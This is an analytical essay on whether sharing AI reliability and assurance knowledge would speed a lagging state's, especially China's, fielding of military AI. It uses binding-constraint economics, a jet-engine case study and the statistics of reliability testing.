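# Is reliability what holds back a lagging state's military AI?

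## The claim and the premises it rests on

Militaries that compete in artificial intelligence (AI) also share an interest in keeping it from going wrong. A drone that strays over a border, or a warning system that mistakes an exercise for an attack, endangers both sides. Researchers have therefore proposed that rivals work together on AI safety by agreeing on terms, comparing test methods, and perhaps writing common standards. Some of the same researchers warn that a method that makes a weapon less prone to accidents also makes it more reliable, and that a military may deploy it sooner as a result. If unreliable systems are what holds a rival back, help with safety could speed its deployment more than better algorithms would.

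Andrew Imbrie and Elsa Kania gave an early version of the warning in *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers*, a December 2019 policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They wrote that collaboration on safety can lower the risk of accidents and miscalculation among great powers, but may also make machine learning more reliable and so let rivals deploy military systems built on it "more quickly and effectively". They published nearly the same sentence for a wider readership on 28 January 2020, in Defense One's *Great Powers Must Talk to Each Other About AI*.

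In the article, which CSET carries in full, Imbrie and Kania recommend that rivals cooperate through expert dialogues, joint work on how to verify and validate autonomous vehicles, and eventually talks between militaries. Their precedent is the permissive action link, a cryptographic lock against unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon, which the United States developed and offered to share during the Cold War. Gupta (2020), in *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers (Research Summary)*, counts shared standards for testing among the brief's proposals, so the measures that Imbrie and Kania favor are also the ones that would carry the risk. They leave it to others to determine how much various countries care about safety, reliability and assurance when they field weapons, and a good part of the argument depends on the answer.

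Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz restated the worry a year later in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute. The paper discusses confidence-building measures, which are steps that states take to prevent a war nobody intends. One such measure would be for countries to publish how they test military AI. Scharre and Horowitz noted that success would have a drawback, because every country, including adversaries, would then know more about designing good tests and could field more effective systems. In their view, each state would have to weigh whether a rival with better AI is more dangerous than a rival with unsafe AI.

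Neither warning includes the comparison with better algorithms. That is a stronger claim than "sharing may help them", and it needs more support.

### The PLA and its lag

Imbrie and Kania considered both Russia and China. They observed that Russia was already testing and even fielding unmanned, AI-enabled weapons in Syria, so it does not seem to have been waiting for dependable systems. China is the more interesting case because it has large ambitions and a strong technology industry but little visible deployment.

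The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is China's military and answers to the Chinese Communist Party. Its main services are an army, a navy, an air force and a rocket force. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026) covers all four in assessing whether the PLA is ready for battle. The PLA's leaders describe modernization in three stages, which Stokes (2024) explained to a commission of the US Congress in *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People’s Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*. Mechanization means fielding modern ships, aircraft and vehicles. Informatization means linking them to networks such as GPS. Intelligentization means building AI, along with big data, quantum computing and other new technologies, into the joint force. The PLA declared mechanization complete in 2020, and that year Beijing set the goal of advancing all three together by 2027. The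 PLA is therefore adding AI while it is still building its networks.

RAND (2026), a US research organization, describes intelligentization as a top priority of Xi Jinping and ties it to the aim of matching or surpassing the US military by mid-century. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) gives 2049 as China's target date for a "world-class" military. *浅析AI赋能机理* (2026), an essay in the PLA's own newspaper, PLA Daily, on how AI adds to combat power, treats the study of that question as a key to operational advantage.

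In this argument, a lagging state such as China is one that trails a competitor in putting military AI into service, whatever its standing in civilian AI. Stokes considered Chinese drone companies world-class at flying swarms that depend on AI, and thought the image recognition and biometrics used in domestic surveillance probably help the PLA too. But as of February 2024, he found extensive military research and experiment and only sparse open evidence of specific AI systems in the field. No lethal PLA weapon appeared to him to have meaningful AI-enabled autonomy. The United States, meanwhile, has used AI to help plan an air campaign against Iran, according to *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report on Chinese military thinking.

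China keeps its programs secret and software does not show up on satellite images, so part of the apparent lag may only reflect what outsiders cannot see. But if the lag is real, it explains why the reliability argument has some appeal. A country whose firms can fly drone swarms is not obviously short of algorithms, so its military is probably slowed somewhere between developing systems in the laboratory and fielding them in units, and untrustworthy systems are one possible cause.

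### Three systems

"Military AI" covers machines with very little in common, and a premise that holds for one may fail for another. Three examples will recur.

The first is an attack drone that recognizes targets. Its onboard software compares the camera image with what it has learned about targets such as tanks and trucks, then picks one to strike. An error can kill the wrong people within seconds and cannot be undone. Gertz, in *China shifting military forces to advanced drone warfare(Ⅰ)*, quotes a 2025 study in which two Chinese officers write that unmanned warfare is "set to become a primary mode of modern combat".

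A headquarters decision-support system sorts reports, builds a picture of the battle and proposes options to a human commander. In an article Сизов describes, the major general who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University wants algorithms to produce optimal plans and AI to automate decisions in real time. Automating decisions goes beyond decision support because it removes the human choice. A commander who still chooses may catch a mistake, though a bad assumption is hard to spot in a plan that looks good.

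Logistics software forecasts which parts will wear out and where fuel will be needed. Stokes expected the PLA to adopt it relatively early because it resembles commercial products. An error, such as a truck arriving with the wrong gearbox, shows up within days and does little harm.

### What the terms mean

Fielding means giving a system to operational units for real use. For example, an attack drone counts as fielded if it is in a brigade's stores and crews have orders to fly it in combat, but not if it has only been shown at a parade or is still on order from a factory.

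Raw performance is how well a system does its task in the conditions its designers had in mind. Suppose the drone's software names the right vehicle 99 times in 100 on clear daytime images. That sounds excellent. Reliability is a different quantity: the probability that a system does what its users require of it, for a stated time, in stated conditions. Suppose that the requirement is a whole sortie without a misidentification, and that the drone examines 50 vehicles on the way. If its errors are independent of one another, the probability of a clean sortie is 0.99 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 60 percent. (The numbers are invented, but the gap between the two figures is not a trick of the example. Small error rates add up over a mission.)

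Both figures assume that conditions are as expected. Robustness is how well performance holds up when conditions differ from those in training, or when an enemy interferes. An example is the same drone flying over snow and looking for tanks hidden under netting. Scharre and Horowitz describe AI systems that do well in the laboratory, sometimes better than people, and then fail badly when the environment changes. They add that militaries often lack the large data sets that machine learning depends on, especially for rare events such as a nuclear attack.

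Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system will behave as required. A headquarters has assurance about its decision-support software when it has exercise records, fault logs and a reasoned argument from them that staff can rely on the output. Assurance therefore depends on what people know about a system as well as on the system itself, and software can be highly reliable without anyone having the evidence to show it. Assurance knowledge is knowledge of how to make systems dependable and how to show that they are, through test design, monitoring, standards and safety arguments.

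Test and evaluation is the set of trials and analyses a military uses to decide whether a system is fit for service. For logistics software, it might mean running the program alongside human planners for three months and comparing both sets of forecasts with the parts that units actually consumed.

Official language tends to blur these distinctions. The US Defense Department's 2020 AI principles, which CNAS reprints, include one headed "Reliable". It requires that each system have well-defined uses, and that its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses be tested and assured throughout its life. This is a rule about producing evidence, although its heading names a property of the machine. The warning about sharing safety methods is ambiguous in the same way, because "improving reliability" can mean reducing failures or providing better proof that a system is reliable.

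### The argument in five premises

Spelled out, the strong version of the claim needs all of the following:

1. One constraint limits how fast the rival fields military AI.
2. That constraint is untrustworthy systems, and not data, chips, networks or command.
3. What the rival is missing is knowledge of how to make systems reliable and how to show that they are.
4. Without that knowledge, the rival would wait and not field unreliable systems.
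5. The rival does not already have the knowledge, and could absorb it if others supplied it.

These premises imply that assurance knowledge would speed up fielding. The comparison with better algorithms also follows, because improving something that is not the constraint changes nothing for the time being. But a better algorithm may also fail less often, which would relax the constraint too. The comparison is therefore clearest for algorithms that improve raw performance without changing reliability.

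Even if each premise is likely, all five together may not be. Someone who gives the first premise a probability of 80 percent, and each later one 80 percent if the earlier ones hold, should give all five together about 33 percent. That is high enough to support the original warning, which is qualified by "may", but too low to support a confident forecast.

### What follows if a premise fails

If premise 1 is false, there is no single constraint to relax. A constraint binds, roughly, when relaxing it would raise output now while relaxing the others would not. A military may have several shortages that it can only overcome together, in which case assurance knowledge alone does little. Or it may have a different bottleneck for each kind of system, such as trust for the attack drone and clean supply records for the logistics software. The claim may then still be true of the drone, but it has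 to be made for each system separately, not for "the rival's military AI" as a whole.

Premise 2 could fail because many obstacles other than reliability might be the main limit. Stokes lists foreign technology controls, a shortage of skilled personnel, divided bureaucracies, corruption, political control and money among the obstacles. He also lists reluctance to trust opaque models, but adds that Chinese leaders might come to trust programmable machines more than people. If one of the other obstacles is the real limit, assurance knowledge has no effect on fielding today. It could still matter later, once the PLA has the chips or networks it needs and reliability becomes the next obstacle, so the failure of premise 2 only postpones the danger.

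Premise 3 could also fail even if the first two hold. Untrustworthy systems may be the bottleneck, but more knowledge may not remove it. Engineers may know how to test a target recognizer but have no combat images to test it on. Or the evidence may be complete, but a commander who fears blame for a machine's mistake leaves the system switched off. In neither case would a foreign manual on test design change much.

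Premise 4 is in tension with what its own proponents have written. Imbrie and Kania note that the challenges of testing and assurance may slow adoption, as the premise requires, but they also fear that military powers will rush out systems that are "unsafe, untested, or unreliable". Scharre went further in Foreign Affairs (2019), arguing that the real danger to each country was a perceived race that would prompt everyone to deploy unsafe AI, rather than falling behind. A state that believes it is in such a race does not wait for proof that its systems are reliable, so help with assurance would give it fewer accidents and more effective weapons without changing when it fields them. Such help might even delay fielding, since Scharre and Horowitz point out that rigorous testing adds time to development. Both claims can be true if a military rushes some systems and holds back others, or waits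 in peacetime and stops waiting when war is near. But they cannot both be true of the same system at the same time, so anyone who uses the argument has to say which systems the rival is holding back.

Premise 5 can fail in two ways. If the rival already has the knowledge, from its own engineers or from published research, then neither sharing nor withholding it makes a difference. The same is true if the rival lacks the knowledge but could not use it, since test methods need ranges, data, trained evaluators and officers with the authority to reject a bad system. Stokes observes that the PLA could imitate or steal foreign technology in the earlier stages of its modernization, whereas intelligentization requires new technologies and new ideas about how to use them. It is disputed how much assurance methods resemble a design that can be copied and how much they resemble a skill that an organization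 has to build for itself. It is also disputed whether states can share the safety-enhancing part without the rest.

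## What it means for a constraint to bind

According to the first two premises, one constraint limits how fast a rival fields military AI, and untrustworthy systems are that constraint. Economists define such a constraint exactly, and their definition excludes several things that people commonly call bottlenecks.

### Shadow prices

Suppose a military wants to field as many AI systems as it can this year, and each system requires training data, testing, network capacity and factory time. An input's shadow price is the number of extra systems the military could field per extra unit of that input, given slightly more of it and the same amount of everything else. If some training data is sitting unused, more data would add no systems, so its shadow price is zero. If finished drones are waiting for a test team, a second team would get some of them into service, so testing has a positive shadow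 price. A constraint binds when its shadow price is above zero, and it is *the* binding constraint when all the other shadow prices are zero.

In symbols, let x be a fielding plan and f(x) its output. The plan uses an amount gᵢ(x) of input i, of which the military has bᵢ. The problem is to

maximize f(x), subject to gᵢ(x) ≤ bᵢ for every input i.

Write F(b) for the largest output that the stocks b allow. The shadow price of input i is the rate at which F rises with bᵢ:

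λᵢ = ∂F/∂bᵢ ≥ 0.

At the best plan x*, and under standard mathematical conditions, every input also satisfies

λᵢ × (bᵢ − gᵢ(x*)) = 0.

The bracket is the slack, the part of the stock that the plan leaves unused. Since the product is zero, an input with slack must have a shadow price of zero. Mathematicians call this condition complementary slackness. The λs are the problem's Lagrange multipliers, and *Shadow Prices and Lagrangian Duality* explains why economists call them shadow prices, using the example of a firm that makes several goods.

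However, an input can run out and still have a shadow price of zero if another input runs out at the same point. Many textbooks call any constraint without slack "binding", but that sense is too weak for the argument about assurance. The argument requires that another test range would increase the PLA's fielding, not just that its existing ranges are fully booked.

Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005), in *Growth Diagnostics*, applied this reasoning to countries that stay poor despite reform. They modeled each obstacle as a gap between what an activity is worth to society and what it is worth to the person who might undertake it. They gave each gap a multiplier, which measures the direct gain from narrowing the gap a little and falls to zero once the gap closes. Narrowing one gap can also increase the harm from another. For example, lowering a tariff on steel makes a protected car industry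 more profitable, so an industry that was already too large draws in more resources. Similarly, approving drones faster could overload an already congested radio network. Since nobody can work out all these side effects in advance, Hausmann and colleagues advised governments to start with the gap that has the largest multiplier, because its direct gain is most likely to outweigh the side effects.

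### What is not a binding constraint

People complain about the limits they run into, which may not be the ones that hold back output. Ricardo Hausmann gave the example of the Sahara, where camels thrive and hippopotamuses do not, which suggests that water is the limit. Dani Rodrik concluded that asking successful firms about their main problems could mislead, because the firms that succeed may be the ones that cope best with the real shortage. Hahn, in *Dani Rodrik on camels and economic growth*, doubted this because a camel in a desert would presumably still worry about water. He suggested separating the constraints on existing firms from those that stop new firms from appearing. That distinction matters for military AI. Officers who use a fielded logistics program can complain about its slow connection, but no users can report the problems of an attack drone that never passed its trials.

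A weakness can also be real without limiting performance at present. Hausmann and colleagues compared Brazil and El Salvador, which both had low saving, little schooling and slow growth. In Brazil, the shortage of savings did seem to bind. The country had borrowed abroad until lenders doubted that it could repay, and in 1998 its overnight interest rate was over 30 percent after inflation. Its returns to schooling were also among the highest in Latin America. In El Salvador, interest rates were among the lowest in the region, banks had more money than domestic borrowers wanted, and returns to schooling were below the regional average. More saving would have done little there because investors lacked projects worth funding. Similarly, better test methods may do little for a military that has too little data to build anything worth testing.

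Other constraints bind only later. The Dominican Republic grew quickly for more than a decade after modest reforms, then had a banking crisis in 2002. Hausmann and colleagues thought that growth had raised the shadow price of better institutions until weak institutions became the limit on further growth. An analyst who looked only at the early years would have concluded that weak institutions did no harm.

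Whether a constraint binds therefore depends on how scarce the other inputs are. Santos and Hani (2021), in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, stress that skills hold a country back only when they are scarcer than the inputs that go with them, so studying skills alone can't settle the question. Similarly, a long list of the PLA's difficulties with testing would not show that testing binds without also examining data, chips, networks and command.

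### A worked example

Suppose a military fields as many systems each year as the lowest of four limits allows. In this invented example, its assurance allows 40, its data 60, its networks 70 and its factories 200, so it fields 40. Assurance has a shadow price of one, because the capacity to assure one more system puts one more in the field. The other three inputs have shadow prices of zero, because more of them would add no systems.

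Now suppose that foreign help doubles assurance capacity to 80. Fielding rises to only 60 systems, because data has become the limit. The shadow price of assurance falls from one to zero, and a quarter of assurance capacity goes unused. If the military instead obtains an algorithm that makes each system 20 percent more useful and no easier to assure, it still fields 40 systems, but they are as useful as 48 of the old ones.

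The table also shows what happens if assurance and data trade places. Networks and production stay at 70 and 200 throughout.

| Case | Assurance allows | Data allows | Systems fielded | Worth, in old systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance is scarcest | 40 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| … and assurance doubles | 80 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| … or performance rises 20% | 40 | 60 | 40 | 48 |
| Data is scarcest | 60 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
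| … and assurance doubles | 120 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| … or performance rises 20% | 60 | 40 | 40 | 48 |

When data is the scarcest input, doubling assurance adds nothing, but the better algorithm helps as much as before. The warning about sharing assurance knowledge therefore depends heavily on which input is scarcest.

Which improvement helps more also depends on how large each one is, and the warning leaves that out. When assurance is scarcest, a 20 percent increase in assurance capacity raises the number of systems fielded from 40 to 48, which adds as much total usefulness as a 20 percent better algorithm. Assurance helps more in the table only because the example doubles it. An algorithm that made each system 60 percent more useful would help more than even that doubling. So anyone who claims that help with reliability would do more for a rival than better algorithms needs to estimate the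 size of both improvements as well as identify the bottleneck. The claim is easier to defend if it is about the number of systems fielded, because a better algorithm doesn't change that number.

Two inputs can also tie. If assurance and data each allow 40 systems, more of either one alone adds no systems. Neither input binds, so premise 1 fails, and the military has to overcome both shortages to get more.

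### Chains of steps

A strict minimum is an extreme case, because it makes any improvement outside the bottleneck useless. Suppose instead that a project reaches the field only if the developers gather usable data, the factory builds the system correctly, the system works with the unit's networks, and it passes its acceptance trials. Each of the first three steps succeeds 95 percent of the time, and the trials succeed 60 percent. If the steps are independent, a project reaches the field with probability 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.6, or about 0.51.

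Raising the trials from 0.6 to 0.9 lifts the total to 0.77, while raising one of the other steps from 0.95 to 0.99 lifts it only to 0.54. Even if all three strong steps became perfect, the total would reach only 0.60. The gap arises mostly because the trials have more room to improve. One percentage point gained at the trials adds 0.86 points to the total, and one gained at a strong step adds 0.54. Improving the weakest step still helps most, but improving the others now helps too.

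Michael Kremer built an economic theory on chains like this one. He named it after the O-rings, the seals whose failure in cold weather destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, a machine with thousands of components. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, wrote expected output as

E(y) = kᵅ × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B.

Here n is the number of tasks, k is capital, α determines how strongly output depends on capital, and B is output per worker with one unit of capital if every task goes perfectly. Each q is the expected share of the product's full value that remains after a given worker has done the task. A q of 0.95 may describe a worker who ruins the product one time in twenty, or one who always reduces its value by 5 percent.

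Because the formula multiplies the qs, improving one task is worth more when the other tasks go well. Economists call such inputs complements, and Kremer expressed the property as a positive cross derivative. In the four-step example, raising the q for trials from 0.6 to 0.9 added 26 percentage points. If the other three steps succeeded only 70 percent of the time, the same improvement would add about 10. Help with assurance is therefore worth less to a military that is bad at everything else, and it becomes more valuable to a rival that fixes its data and networks. This is a reason to doubt that assurance knowledge would most help the states that are furthest behind.

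Small differences in quality also compound in the model. Ten tasks done at 99 percent quality each yield 90 percent of full value, while ten done at 95 percent yield 60 percent. Kremer found that when the tasks are done in sequence, the best workers work at the later stages, because a mistake there destroys more finished work. An acceptance trial comes late in the process, so wrongly rejecting a weapon wastes everything the developers and the factory have already spent on it.

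Kremer assumed that quantity cannot make up for quality within the chain, so a restaurant cannot replace one good chef with two mediocre ones. He contrasted this with a second pilot who serves as a backup. For backups the cross derivative is negative, so improving one is worth less when the other is good. Suppose that an attack drone destroys its target 60 percent of the time. If drones fail independently, two succeed 84 percent of the time and three about 94 percent. Making a lone drone 90 percent reliable adds 30 points, but doing the same for one of a pair adds only 12. A military with plenty of cheap drones can therefore make up for poor reliability by sending more of them, provided that a drone that fails only misses its target. If a failing drone might hit friendly troops, every extra drone adds to the danger.

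Different kinds of systems can also substitute for one another. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* offers a theory of why some countries are so much richer than others. In its model, a problem at any point in a production chain can cut output sharply when the inputs are complements. But consumers can easily replace one final product with another, so a country's total output depends disproportionately on its most productive activities. Similarly, a military that could meet the same need with several different systems would field the ones that worked and cancel the rest. The average reliability of its projects would then be a poor predictor of how fast it could field AI.

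### Four tests

Nobody publishes the shadow price of an hour on a Chinese test range, so outsiders have to infer which constraint binds from its symptoms. Lippolis (2022) notes in *Diagnostics for Industrialisation* that the original growth-diagnostics paper gave no explicit rule for choosing between rival explanations. Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner (2008) later provided four tests for doing so in their guide, *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice*.

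**The shadow price is high.** People should be willing to pay a lot for a scarce input, as Brazil did for savings. Posted prices can hide the scarcity. Santos and Hani mention subsidized electricity, which is cheap even where the power keeps failing. Military evaluators have no market price, so the nearest evidence is what a military gives up to get more of them, such as money from other programs.

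**Output changes when a binding constraint changes.** If a lack of savings had been limiting investment in El Salvador, investment should have risen when Salvadorans abroad began to send home much more money. According to Hausmann and colleagues, domestic saving fell by nearly the same amount and investment hardly changed, which suggests that savings were not the binding constraint.

**People try to bypass the constraint.** A firm that cannot hire trained welders may open its own welding school. A military that cannot show that its target recognition is safe may buy a proven foreign system, or use its own only where there are no civilians.

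When an input is scarce, the systems that need it least should do best. If assurance is the scarce input, logistics software should reach units before autonomous attack drones, because it needs less assurance. But logistics software also resembles commercial products and is easier to buy, so it could arrive first for that reason instead.

No single test is conclusive, and Lippolis explains that the guide combines them by Bayesian reasoning, in which each piece of evidence shifts an initial probability. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30 percent chance that assurance binds, and expects to see attempts to bypass it in 80 percent of cases where it does and 40 percent where it does not. Seeing such an attempt raises the probability to 46 percent, and a second, independent sign of the same strength raises it to 63 percent. In practice the second increase would be smaller, because signs are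 rarely independent. For example, a military that pays a high price for an input will usually look for ways around it too.

Economists have found gaps in the method. Lippolis cites an objection by Aghion and Durlauf that it cannot handle an input that lacks both supply and demand. That could easily describe assurance in a military where few people know how to test AI and few commanders ask for tests. The price would look low and nobody would try to work around the constraint, yet the lack of testing might still do damage later. Lippolis also cites Rodriguez, who asked why a government should remove one constraint completely when it could halve two. In their own country reports, the creators of growth diagnostics often recommend working on several constraints.

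### China's jet engines

Military jet engines are a good case for trying out these tests because China struggled with them for decades and outsiders can see which engine a fighter carries. China began developing the WS-10, its own engine for modern fighters, in the 1980s. Early versions had a poor reputation for reliability and needed overhaul much sooner than foreign engines. Meanwhile, the air force flew the J-10, a Chinese fighter that entered service in the 2000s, with a Russian engine from the AL-31 family.

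A short service life is a real weakness, but it does not by itself show that engines limited the air force. Engines that last half as long can keep the same aircraft flying, at extra cost, if the factory makes twice as many and mechanics have time to change them. If the factory cannot make twice as many, the air force runs short of engines, and either more production or more durable engines would help.

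The imports are stronger evidence. China paid for Russian engines over many years and accepted dependence on a foreign supplier for its front-line fighters, which suggests that the constraint had a high shadow price and that China was trying to bypass it. The government also combined its engine makers into one large state company in 2016 and gave it tens of billions of yuan in capital. However, the bypass worked, and China kept fielding fighters while its own engines were unreliable. Domestic engine quality therefore limited the number of fighters with Chinese engines much more than the total number of fighters, so an analyst has to choose which output to explain before asking what binds it.

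It is harder to tell whether easing the constraint raised output. China switched its J-20 stealth fighter from Russian engines to a version of the domestic WS-10 around 2020, and outside estimates of J-20 production rose afterward. Better engines may have allowed the increase, but the manufacturer was expanding its assembly lines at the same time.

The most informative evidence comes from comparing aircraft that need reliability to different degrees. A fighter with one engine usually crashes if the engine fails, while a fighter with two can often fly home. China put the WS-10 into the twin-engined J-11B roughly a decade before it became common in the single-engined J-10. If the main problem had been a shortage of engines, the J-10 would have been the natural place to use them, since it needs only one. The order therefore suggests, but does not prove, that reliability was the main problem.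 The J-10 also needed a modified version of the engine with its gearbox in a different position, and that work may have caused part of the delay.

Even if reliability was the limit, Chinese engineers may have known how to test engines. Test stands can reveal that turbine blades crack too early, but making blades that last requires special alloys and very consistent manufacturing. China had Russian engines to take apart and study, and still needed decades to master production. Better test methods would have helped much more if engineers could not find the faults than if they had found them but could not fix them.

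## Unreliable, unproven and untrusted systems

"Reliability concerns" about military AI can refer to three different obstacles. In a reliability shortfall, the system fails too often. In an evidence shortfall, it works well enough but nobody can show that it does. In a trust shortfall, the evidence exists but commanders or political leaders still refuse to rely on the system. The plausibility of Premise 3, that the rival is missing knowledge, depends on which obstacle the rival faces.

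### Cures

If an attack drone mistakes one tractor in ten for a tank, its makers need more pictures of tractors, a better camera or a better neural network, and testing alone will not provide these. The United States knows a lot about testing, yet its weapons still often miss their reliability targets. IDA, a research institute that works for the Pentagon, attributes this to weak design effort, unrealistic requirements, poor contracts, too little test time, disputes over how to score failures, and known faults that nobody corrected. More knowledge would help with some of these problems, but not with faults that a program has already found and left in place.

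If the drone is good but has flown only ten trial sorties, it needs more trials, which take ranges, targets, spare drones and time. Knowing how to design trials matters more here, because well-designed trials yield more evidence per sortie.

When a military doesn't trust a system, it needs training, clear authority to use the system, and rules about who answers for its mistakes. Psychologists know something about how to train operators and design displays, but an officer's superiors decide whether a machine's error ends his career.

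Outsiders can sometimes tell whether a system is unreliable, unproven or untrusted. Repeated redesign after failed trials suggests that it is unreliable, a finished system still waiting for time on a test range is probably unproven, and crews leaving an approved system switched off suggests that they don't trust it. An officer who calls a system "not reliable enough" could be describing any of these problems.

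### The arithmetic of proof

Suppose a military requires its drone to complete 95 percent of sorties without attacking the wrong target. Evaluators fly n sorties and allow no failures. If the drone's true reliability is R and the sorties are independent, it passes them all with probability Rⁿ. The evaluators want any drone that falls short of the requirement to have at most a 1 − C chance of passing, where C is their chosen confidence. Setting Rⁿ equal to 1 − C and solving for n gives

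n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R),

rounded up to a whole trial. Quality engineers call this the success run theorem, and Jose (2023), in *Deriving the Success Run Theorem*, derives it from the multiplication rule for independent events. The table gives the results at 90 percent confidence, along with the number of trials if the evaluators tolerate one failure.

| Required reliability | Trials, no failures allowed | Trials, one failure allowed |
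|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22 | 38 |
| 95% | 45 | 77 |
| 99% | 230 | 388 |
| 99.9% | 2,302 | 3,889 |

Cutting the permitted failure rate by a factor of ten requires about ten times as many trials. Evaluators can't avoid the extra testing by counting something smaller than a sortie, such as a single vehicle identification. If the drone examines 50 vehicles per sortie, it must identify each one correctly about 99.9 percent of the time to complete 95 percent of its sorties. Proving that takes about 2,245 identifications, almost exactly the number in 45 sorties.

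Good systems also often fail such tests. A drone with a true reliability of exactly 95 percent passes the 45-sortie test only one time in ten, and it would need a reliability of about 99.8 percent to pass nine times in ten. Allowing a failure helps only a little. In an example from a US Defense Department center for test statistics, STAT T&E COE (2013), a drone must average 100 flying hours between failures, and evaluators seek 80 percent confidence by flying 300 hours and allowing one failure. If failures arrive at a constant rate, a drone averaging 200 hours between failures would still fail that test about 44 percent of the time. Better engineering therefore also makes reliability easier to prove, and a military with a mediocre system can easily conclude that it needs more test evidence when it actually needs a more reliable system.

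Many military requirements are modest enough to prove by testing. *Reliability Test Planning Guidance*, from the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E), gives the examples of a fuse that must work more than 90 percent of the time and a howitzer that must have a 75 percent chance of completing an 18-hour mission. By the formula, nine failure-free missions would be enough for the howitzer. But one weapon may have several requirements. If the drone must also avoid attacking friendly troops on 99.99 percent of sorties, showing this with the same confidence takes 23,025 sorties without such an attack.

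### Why learned systems break the assumptions

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, and that the system tested is the one used in war. All three assumptions are harder to meet with systems that learn from data.

Ten sorties over the same range on the same afternoon share their light, weather and targets, so software that misreads a shadow on one sortie may misread it on all ten. Suppose evaluators fly 230 sorties in 23 batches of ten, and results within a batch have a correlation of 0.5. A standard correction from survey statistics divides the total by 1 + 9 × 0.5, which leaves the equivalent of about 42 independent sorties, too few to prove 95 percent reliability, let alone 99 percent.

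Trials may also sample the wrong conditions. Suppose the drone succeeds on 99 percent of sorties in summer and 60 percent over snow, and one trial sortie in ten is over snow. Its average in the trial is 95 percent, but in a winter war its success rate would be 60 percent. If nobody knows what mix of conditions a war will bring, evaluators have to prove the drone in each condition separately, and proving 99 percent reliability in ten conditions takes 2,300 sorties. AI also makes the list of conditions hard to write, according to Wallin and Reddie's *Time to Act* (2023). Engineers can choose tests for ordinary software using a mental model of how it behaves, but AI systems have "corner cases", new situations in which testers struggle to predict their behavior.

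Strictly, a count of successful trials applies only to the version of the software that was tested. An update that fixes one fault can add a worse one, and Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, saw no way to rule that out except to run the new version for a long time without a failure. Retraining a neural network makes this problem worse, since it can change the system's response to almost any image. A developer who releases a new version every month needs another 45 sorties a month to support the 95 percent claim, or a good argument for reusing old results.

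An enemy can make a reliability estimate more misleading than bad weather can, because random trials measure how often failures occur when nobody is looking for them. If one paint pattern in 100,000 makes the drone mistake a tank for a bus, 2,302 random trials will probably miss it, but an enemy who finds the pattern can paint it on every tank.

For some systems, it is unclear what counts as success. Developers have to turn a broad goal, such as compliance with international law, into rules precise enough to test, which Wallin and Reddie call the specification problem. Checking whether a logistics program predicted a broken gearbox is straightforward. Decision-support software is harder to judge, because the plan it proposed may still have been the best one available even if the battle went badly.

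### How far testing can go

Some reliability targets are out of reach even when every assumption holds. Littlewood and Strigini, who study software reliability, considered a program that has run for a time t₀ without failing. For an observer with no earlier evidence, the probability that it runs for a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has a one-half chance of running another 1,000 without one. For even odds of a billion failure-free hours, an observer would first have to watch it run for a billion hours without failing.

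Butler and Finelli did a similar calculation at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. For a system allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure on a ten-hour mission, they calculated that a test would run for about 1.14 million years before the first failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

Fixing bugs as testing finds them brings diminishing returns, so it does not overcome the limits of testing. The bugs that cause failures most often show up early, so later ones take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analyzed, the estimated mean time to failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units between the 40th and 130th failures. That less than fourfold gain required an almost twelvefold increase in total testing time.

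These results apply to extreme requirements, such as those for flight controls or nuclear warning, though they are sometimes quoted as if they ruled out proof for software in general. An attack drone that has to hit its target nine times in ten has a far less demanding requirement.

Systems that make decisions less often can take less time to test. Butler and Finelli's estimate of a million years of testing was for software that takes ten inputs a second, with each test taking a tenth of a second. With the same test time and one input a day, the figure falls to 1.3 years. They warned that slow systems usually take longer to process each input, so the gain may be smaller in practice. Still, a logistics program that issues one forecast a day can work through years of old supply records in an afternoon, if those records exist.

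### What better methods can save

Earlier evidence can replace some live trials. In the simplest version of Littlewood and Strigini's fuller formula, this evidence counts as b extra hours of failure-free running. After t₀ hours of live testing without failure, the chance of surviving a further time t is then (b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t). If simulations and component tests justify a b of 600, then 400 failure-free live hours give even odds of another 1,000. A skilled evaluator can also learn more from the same data. *Value of Statistical Thinking in DOD T and E*, a 2016 set of slides from the Pentagon's test office, gives the example of a US warship whose overall reliability evaluators had to estimate by combining results from its computers, sensors, communications and gun. But evaluators have to justify their choice of b, and it may need to be very large. Littlewood and Strigini found that for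 even odds of a million failure-free hours after only a thousand hours of testing, an observer would have to start with a b of roughly a million.

Simulation is the obvious way to run trials cheaply. Returning to the subject after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that fast computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The remaining doubts are whether the simulator is faithful and whether the program that marks the results does so correctly. A million simulated sorties over snow are weak evidence if the snow is modelled wrongly, and checking the model requires real flights over snow.

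CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) gives similar advice. It lists 22 practices that a group of American, Chinese, Indian and European experts agreed on over nearly two years. These include testing in conditions as close as possible to those of use, planning how to validate any simulation, testing the whole system as well as its parts, and checking again when the operating environment changes. Most of this advice is about where to get evidence, and following it takes more testing.

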